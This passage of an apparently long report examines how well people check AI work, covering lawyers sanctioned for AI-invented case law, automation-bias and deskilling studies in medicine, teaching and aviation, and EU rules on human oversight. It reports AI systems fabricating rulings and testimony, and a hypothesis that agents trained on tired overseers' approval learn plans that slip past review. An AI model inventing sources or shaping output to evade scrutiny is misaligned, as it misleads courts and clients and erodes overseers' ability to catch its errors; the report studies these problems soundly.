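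Mistakes enter when professionals sign AI-assisted work they have not checked. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

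The effort of checking cannot fully explain this, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Some of these lawyers may not have known that an AI could invent one, but that does not excuse the lawyer in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 staff. When the lawyer learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he sent the court a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

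The cases in that filing were real, so searching for them would not have revealed the errors. Someone had to read each decision and compare it with the argument. Charlotin's entry for one British immigration case from November 2025 lists one invented case and four misrepresented ones. As lawyers adopt software that confirms whether citations exist, a larger share of the remaining errors are likely to be misrepresentations, which take longer to find.

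Courts are also unusually good at finding such errors because the opposing side gains from exposing them, whereas nobody has the same incentive to check the references in an internal memo.

### When is checking finished?

Karen Feigh, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies how people work with machines, calls the effort of checking an AI's work the verification burden. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her explaining that people can usually tell when something they are writing is good enough, but find it hard to know when to stop checking because they do not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

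Suppose an assistant drafts a report with 50 factual statements. Each has a 2% chance of being wrong and takes three minutes to check. There is a 64% chance that the report contains at least one error. A worker who checks half the statements and finds nothing wrong has spent 75 minutes, and there is still a 40% chance of an error in the other half. The worker also doesn't know that the error rate is 2%, and 25 correct statements in a row are compatible with a rate as high as 11%. Checking all 50 statements takes two and a half hours and still doesn't reveal what the assistant left out.

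A worker who knew the error rate could work out which statements to check. A three-minute check that removes a 2% risk of error is worthwhile if the error would take more than 150 minutes to fix. A mistake in the amount of somebody's pension would easily take that long, but a wrong date in the background section might not. An office can therefore save much of the effort by deciding in advance which items staff must always check, instead of telling them to read the whole draft carefully.

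According to the headline of Wilkins's article, errors are erasing any productivity gains from AI. That goes well beyond the evidence, since checking a draft may still take less time than writing one. But the claim was true in at least one good experiment. In 2025, the research organization METR had 16 experienced developers carry out 246 programming tasks on projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced, so checking explains only part of the delay. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which suggests that people are poor judges of how much time checking takes. In early 2026, METR wrote that newer tools were probably speeding developers up.

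### The colleague who receives the result

A worker who doesn't check an assistant's output can leave colleagues to deal with the problems. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp use the word "workslop" for AI-written work that looks finished but lacks substance. In their 2025 survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated each case took nearly two hours to deal with. People also sent their colleagues bad memos before AI, and the survey did not measure how much time those wasted. But a careless memo used to take some effort to write and often looked careless, while an assistant can produce one in seconds that looks as polished as a good one.

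Programmers see this in code review, where one person usually has to approve another's changes. On the teams that used AI heavily in the Faros data, changes spent 91% longer in review. Some of that extra time may have been spent waiting in a queue, since nearly twice as many changes were arriving. The time an assistant saves the programmer who writes a change therefore doesn't fully measure what it saves the team.

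The recipient may also assume that the sender has already checked. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a federal case in Delaware in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief containing authorities that an AI had invented. The local counsel, one of the three, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. The judge fined only the other two.

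## How well do human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

Colleagues, patients, courts and others who receive an AI's work usually have to trust that somebody checked it. In experiments, reviewers catch some of an AI's mistakes, but they also accept wrong answers they would not have given on their own and overrule some correct ones. The size of these effects is less certain, because several of the best-known experiments had no comparison group working without AI.

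### Four ways to miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both tendencies in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. For some of them, a computer also monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. The computer was usually right but, unlike the gauges, not always.

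When the computer failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, which is an error of commission. A clerk who doubts everything the assistant writes may avoid errors of commission but still make errors of omission by never looking at what the assistant left out. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission when they took their frozen alarms to mean that the grid was fine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports both patterns in medical imaging, where readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

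Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. It doesn't require trust in machines, since a number from a colleague or an old file can have the same effect. Someone who starts from an answer may also look mainly for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check long answers from GPT-4 by researching them online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Telling staff to look things up may therefore make them more confident in an AI's answers without making their reviews more accurate.

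Vigilance falls as people keep watching for something that seldom happens, as Bainbridge warned. Reviewers can also choose to put in less effort while still fresh. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. That is a sensible way to save time if confident predictions are nearly always right, but it means confident mistakes get the least scrutiny.

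Finally, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, and varied how often a tool was present. The last column of the table below applies their miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images that contained a tool | Tools that people missed | Misses per 1,000 images |
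| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People who seldom find anything, including experts, stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms to a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the women had cancer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, point out that such misses can spread when people label training data, because the AI learns from the wrong labels.

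When tools were rare, searchers missed a much larger share of them but far fewer in total. If reviewers respond to an AI's mistakes in the same way, they will miss a larger share of the mistakes a more accurate AI makes, but fewer errors will get through overall.

In the experiments below, the AI was wrong in 30% or more of the cases by design, because studying its mistakes at a much lower error rate would have required thousands of cases. Mistakes may be rarer at work, where a reviewer might see one wrong draft in a hundred, and that reviewer could well miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

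### Doctors with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues studied how people responded to an AI that got steadily worse. The participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but set its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and never in the last ten. In the last ten they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further hint that something was broken.

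The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing (a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves). This group's first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. They too often changed their answers when the AI's advice differed from them.

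Judging each recording before seeing the AI's advice did not help. On the last ten recordings, people who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the advice straight away got 65%. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that judging first reduced accuracy, but the researchers had predicted that it would improve it. The result also makes it hard to blame anchoring alone, since the people who judged first had already formed their own view when they saw the AI's answer.

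Few participants realized that the AI had deteriorated. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly whether the system had changed. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0. Participants lost confidence in their own classifications sooner, including those whose unaided answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

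Reviewers also lowered accuracy when the AI worked well. In the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%. Even if every participant accepted the AI's one wrong answer, they must have rejected at least 9% of its right answers.

A real malfunction might be easier to notice, because a doctor can normally examine the patient and read their history, whereas these participants had only a sound, a picture and a few facts such as the patient's age group. But few real systems go from good to useless within 40 cases, and a slow decline in a busy clinic could be much harder to notice.

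People notice an AI's mistakes when the task is easy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified simple images with a biased AI. Afterwards, 82% of those given no warning said they had detected errors, and a warning raised this to 93%. But those who accepted the most bad advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful. If an organization asks its staff whether they find an assistant useful, the most favorable answers may come from those who check it least.

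People can also follow bad advice on easy tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. Those with a biased AI made almost no mistakes when its advice was right, but on the one kind of image where it was wrong, they made more mistakes than people working alone.

### Harm compared with what?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six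 cases.

Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, but both groups had sound advice on three of them, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large. Physicians given the flawed advice got 76% of their top diagnoses right, compared with 91% in the other group. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they got about 62% of those diagnoses right, nearly 29 points below the other group.

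But the trial had no physicians working without AI, so some of the difference must come from good advice helping the other group rather than from bad advice doing harm. The training may also have helped somewhat, which the trial couldn't test because every participant had taken it. Sánchez classes the evidence on automation bias as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect, partly because trials like this one lack the comparison needed to establish it.

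*Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. After ten images with correct suggestions, they read 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%.

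Even the most experienced group caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, though experience clearly helped. The right and wrong suggestions came with different images, so the gap may partly reflect how hard those images were. The readers also had to pick an exact category, so a reader's mistake didn't always mean they had overlooked a cancer.

An American experiment had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten real patients from past records, both with and without AI (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). They saw each patient's vital signs and test results, and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that the patient was heading for an emergency, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). When they had AI, it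 predicted the chance of an emergency, marked the relevant data, or did both.

Compared with having no tool, accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance got worse by more than 100% when the AI was most wrong. The same tool therefore improved performance with some patients and worsened it with others. These percentages are relative changes in a measure based on the ratings of concern, so they don't mean that participants misjudged every patient.

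The marked data should have helped participants spot bad predictions, because the marks sometimes did not support the prediction. But the marks had little influence, and participants mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Morey and colleagues concluded that anyone testing an AI for such work should test it together with its users, on cases where it does well, moderately and badly. A hospital that tested only the AI, or only its average effect, would not have learned which patients the AI put at risk.

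### Do outcomes teach reviewers that the AI is wrong?

Reviewers might learn to distrust a faulty AI once they see what happens to their patients or customers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

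The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the treatment worked for each group.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective treatment: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
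| Effective treatment: average rating (correct answer 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Useless treatment: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless treatment: average rating (correct answer 0) | 68 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. They gave an effective treatment to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. A bank whose staff lend mainly to customers that an AI recommends would have a similar problem, because it would see few repayments from customers the AI wrongly rejected.

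That explanation does not account for the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. The physicians still believed the labels, although the outcomes did not support them. They also believed that a useless treatment worked, but people often make that mistake, with or without AI, when most patients recover anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable to defer to the AI at first. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to, though by the sixtieth patient they had one. However, the task was very artificial, and a specialist who knew the disease might have become suspicious much sooner.

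### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If so, the experiments measure a general weakness of human judgement and provide little evidence about AI. Without AI, doctors still receive mistaken referral letters and clerks still inherit colleagues' bad calculations.

Vinas and colleagues found some support for this. They had run the same task in 2025 with members of the public, without describing the labels as coming from an AI, and got much the same result.

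In a larger experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. To compare the two sources directly, the researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The pupil's work and the wrong mark were the same for both groups.

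| | Fair mark 8 (existing mark too harsh) | Fair mark 2 (existing mark too lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Average distance from the fair mark, AI label | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's left teachers 0.3 points further from the fair mark after adjustment, a 22% larger gap. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. In both versions, most of the uncorrected error remained even when teachers thought the mark was a colleague's. Anchoring or respect for a colleague's judgement could explain this, but the experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody marked the exercise from scratch.

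Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the algorithm look competent. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated the human marker as more able than the algorithm in both versions, and they gave these ratings after choosing a mark. The label's effect seemed strongest among younger, more educated and technically confident teachers. These differences between groups were uncertain, but they don't support picking the most enthusiastic users as reviewers.

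Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem largely right about the psychology. A faulty AI could still cause an organization more trouble than a faulty colleague, because it may give every reviewer the same wrong advice on the same day. But its advice could also be right more often than a colleague's, and then the same tendency to follow advice would do less harm.

Another objection is that many participants had no reason to care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts a task unlike their own work. Studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker bias, and these included all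 four that found none.

The categories in the survey's breakdown add up to ten studies rather than nine, and 13 studies are few for such a conclusion. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts doing something close to their normal work, and bad suggestions still seemed to affect them strongly, so expertise alone does not reliably protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes. Ziadeh and Knoche may still be right about motivation, because no real patient depended on any of these answers. Experiments cannot easily settle this, since it would be unethical to deliberately give doctors wrong advice about their patients.

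### Are people and AI better together?

The largest summary of this research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

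Combining people with an AI usually beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations lost accuracy when people had to make a decision and gained when they created something, such as a piece of writing, though far fewer experiments had tested creative tasks. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

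One plausible reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can also tell when it has made a mistake, while people who are worse have to guess when to step in. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers will have to guess. However, a reviewer who is less accurate overall can still have information the AI lacks, such as that a pension member has just phoned to report a divorce.

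Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for longer were less likely to be right. Many participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy works well as long as people know things the AI does not, but this advantage shrinks as the AI improves.

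People can also rely too little on an AI. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If automation bias had been the doctors' main problem, they would have scored much closer to the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own knowledge than because they underestimated the AI.

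Under-use and automation bias can occur in the same office. A reviewer who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. Telling that reviewer to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer bad answers but also reject more good ones.

Results are better when people can quickly check what the AI has found. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible polyp on the screen for the doctor to examine. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviewed, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer. The Swedish screening trial had a similar advantage because radiologists could look at the areas the AI had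 marked.

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), 288 researchers formed 103 teams and tried to reproduce published findings in social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little supervision. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but no better than those without AI. The AI-led teams had a reproduction rate of 37%, and Brodeur and colleagues thought their approach could still be useful where a paper would otherwise go unchecked for lack of time or money.

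Most of the AI systems in these experiments are much weaker than current ones. A current model would make fewer mistakes for reviewers to catch, but the meta-analysis gives some reason to expect that reviewers would also add less, or do more harm, when they intervened.

### Two tests of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of effective human oversight. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

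The pension office needs the first test if it would otherwise send the assistant's letters unread, because that test shows whether the clerk's review improves them. If clerks would otherwise write the letters by hand, the office needs the second test to see whether using the assistant has made things worse.

While the AI was good, Schlicker's participants were less accurate than the AI alone, at 81% compared with 90%. They were more accurate than the AI in the three blocks after it deteriorated, which is the study's best evidence that reviewers provide some protection. But the AI was easy to beat by then, because there were only two possible answers and random guessing would get about half of them right, far more than an AI that is always wrong. In the same three blocks, the participants did worse than people who judged the sounds without an AI.

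It is easy for a pair to pass at least one of the two tests, because it fails both only if it does no better than the AI alone and worse than the person alone. The combinations in the meta-analysis passed the second test on average, although they did worse than the better partner alone. A manager who chooses the test after seeing the results could therefore call almost any arrangement a success.

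An average can also hide a malfunction. Suppose doctors judge 75% of heart sounds correctly on their own, 81% with a working AI, and 58% with a malfunctioning one. The AI then improves their average accuracy as long as it fails less than about a quarter of the time. Most hospitals would replace a system long before it failed that often, so the arrangement would probably pass the second test over a year. But it would fail during the weeks of a malfunction, when the hospital most needs its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

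The second test also requires a recent measure of how well people do without the AI. A hospital could get one by having doctors read a random sample of cases unaided. An old figure would not reflect later changes in the doctors' own ability. But if that ability had declined, a recent figure would make the test easier to pass, even though patients were no better off.

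## Do people lose the skill they need to review AI?

People judge an AI's work mostly with knowledge they gained by doing that work themselves. A clerk who has calculated hundreds of pensions may notice that a figure looks too high for someone with 12 years of service. Once an assistant does the calculations, the clerk gets less practice, and clerks who join later may never get any. Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use therefore applies to checking a machine's work as well as to taking over from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the overseer's ability as one of the conditions for catching an AI's errors, along with how detectable the errors are and whether the overseer can do anything about them.

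Staff turnover can lower the catch rate even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose clerks who have worked out pensions by hand catch half of the assistant's wrong drafts, and clerks without that experience catch a fifth. Each year, 15% of the remaining experienced clerks leave and are replaced by inexperienced ones. After five years, 56% of the staff have never worked out a pension by hand, and the office's catch rate has dropped from 50% to 33%. If the assistant still produces 200 wrong drafts a month, the clerks now miss 133 instead of 100. An assistant that made a quarter fewer errors would bring that number back to 100.

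### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who regularly used AI to find adenomas got worse at finding them without it. Four Polish clinics introduced the AI at the end of 2021. After that, it was active on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

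Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain it.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they looked. The patients were also slightly younger, though more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection fell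 most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which would also happen if their earlier rates came from a few unusually good months.

Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it, although a randomized trial had found that this AI raised detection by about a fifth. The low rate could mean that doctors had lost skill or that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

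Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. That would be a lapse of attention, which might pass quickly. If the effect is real, some trials also overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare doctors using it with the same doctors on a day without it.

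### Contrary results

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

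| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using the AI as before they started. The less experienced ones seemed to improve, but the improvement nearly disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss smaller than the Polish one.

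The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study of 4,712 patients at one hospital, found no decline in adenoma detection during colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas maintained a higher detection rate. The researchers had tried to match the groups, but the patients examined without AI had 31 invasive cancers, compared with 16 in the AI group. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they attribute this gap to unmeasured differences between the patients and judge that research on the question varies too much for a definite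 conclusion.

These studies give weak evidence that doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the days without it, and no good evidence of a lasting loss of skill. However, all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed to places they should look. An assistant that does the whole task leaves people with much less practice.

### The accountants who had to relearn their job

For seven years, an accounting firm in northern Europe used software to do nearly all the work of calculating how much value clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery lost each year and preparing the tax reports. The firm then got rid of the software. Because accounting and tax rules differed, someone had to track the difference between the two sets of figures over many years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 13 people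 at the firm and three outside it.

With the program, errors in the reports went from frequent to rare. The accountants began sending reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested. The accountants rarely used the feature that showed how the program had reached a figure. The firm had assigned one employee to keep up with the rules and teach them to the others. An accountant who had joined at about the same time as the program was introduced said she often stopped listening during the lessons because the program already took care of the rules.

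In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT, and the employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants had not known that the program had been recording them or that this was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier. The accountants then studied old files and tax law and attended compulsory training, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

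Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who rely on software become complacent, pay less attention to the task and forget how it works. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. Meanwhile, managers see good results and stop insisting on training.

UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) covers only one firm, chosen because the problem had already come to light, and did not test anybody's skills. It also isn't clear that the software increased total errors. The firm had seven years with few mistakes and then a bad period, but the study does not count the errors in either. The accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial. The firm may have been lucky, though, because if the supplier had put a wrong tax rule into the program, the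 accountants would probably have sent the results to the tax agency without reading them.

### What pilots forget

Researchers have worried about fading skills longest in aviation, where autopilots do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking required to fly by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument.

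The study did not measure these pilots' skills earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much they had lost. But the pattern is discouraging for people who review AI, because checking a pension letter depends on this kind of thinking and hardly on manual skill.

Pilots may also lack a skill because nobody taught it to them. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Regular practice at low altitude would not have taught them that skill.

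The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Since 2019, it has also required simulator training in hand-flown departures and arrivals, unreliable airspeed readings and stalls. The advice about ordinary flights is not binding, and in 2016 a government inspector found that the FAA had limited ability to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

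### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to follow many fast steps and keeps getting requests for approval. They get tired and start approving without much thought, while doing less of the work that would keep their judgement sharp.

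Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment themselves. They have fairly good evidence that overseers take shortcuts, including the interviews with programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But the interviewers did not follow the programmers over time, so the interviews cannot show that anyone's ability had declined. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but that experiment did not test whether programmers who use agents become worse at finding bugs.

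Their argument also combines separate problems. Evidence that reviewers are tired does not show that they have lost skill, and the remedies differ. A tired reviewer needs a break, one who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice, and one who never learned it needs teaching.

The most speculative part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument concerns training. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve any plan that reads well, training could reward agents for plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseers even less careful. They call this loop "potential". They have evidence for some links in the loop, such as people's preference for models that agree with them, but not for the whole.

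They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but faster improvement could also mean fewer errors for overseers to miss.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Some skills no longer matter once a machine takes over. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gear in a car with an automatic gearbox. An office can ask whether its clerks need a skill to notice a wrong letter, or to write a correct one during an outage. Pension clerks don't need to multiply quickly, but they need to know which rules apply after a divorce. If the assistant becomes so much better than the clerks that their corrections do more harm than good, even this knowledge may stop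 being useful for review, and the office should then stop counting their review as a safeguard.

People can also learn from an AI assistant. Clinicians in the first Penda study triggered fewer red signals over time, which may mean they learned from the assistant, but the study did not test them without it. That tool may be better for learning than one that drafts the answer, because the clinicians had to make their own decisions first.

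Scheduled practice is the most direct remedy, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Suppose a pension letter takes 40 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant. If clerks write one letter in 20 by hand, the average rises to 11.5 minutes, and the office keeps 95% of the time the assistant saves. The assistant can check these letters before they go out, so practice need not cause more errors for members.

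Nobody knows whether one letter in 20 is enough. The pilot study suggests that clerks should practise on awkward files, which require them to work out which rules apply. The office would also need some randomly chosen letters to measure how accurate its clerks are without the assistant. At one in 20, a clerk who handles 2,000 letters a year would write only 100 without the assistant. New clerks need much more practice than that, so the office might have them write every letter themselves for the first few months and accept that they will be slow.

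## What do rules that require a human reviewer assume, and who is blamed when review fails?

An office may keep clerks reviewing letters long after they have lost the skill to do it well, because the law requires a person to be involved. Such rules usually set out what a reviewer should be able to do, but not how many errors the reviewer must catch. When an error gets through, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame.

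### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and assessing claims for public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that drafts letters for a private pension scheme may fall outside these categories.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

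- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

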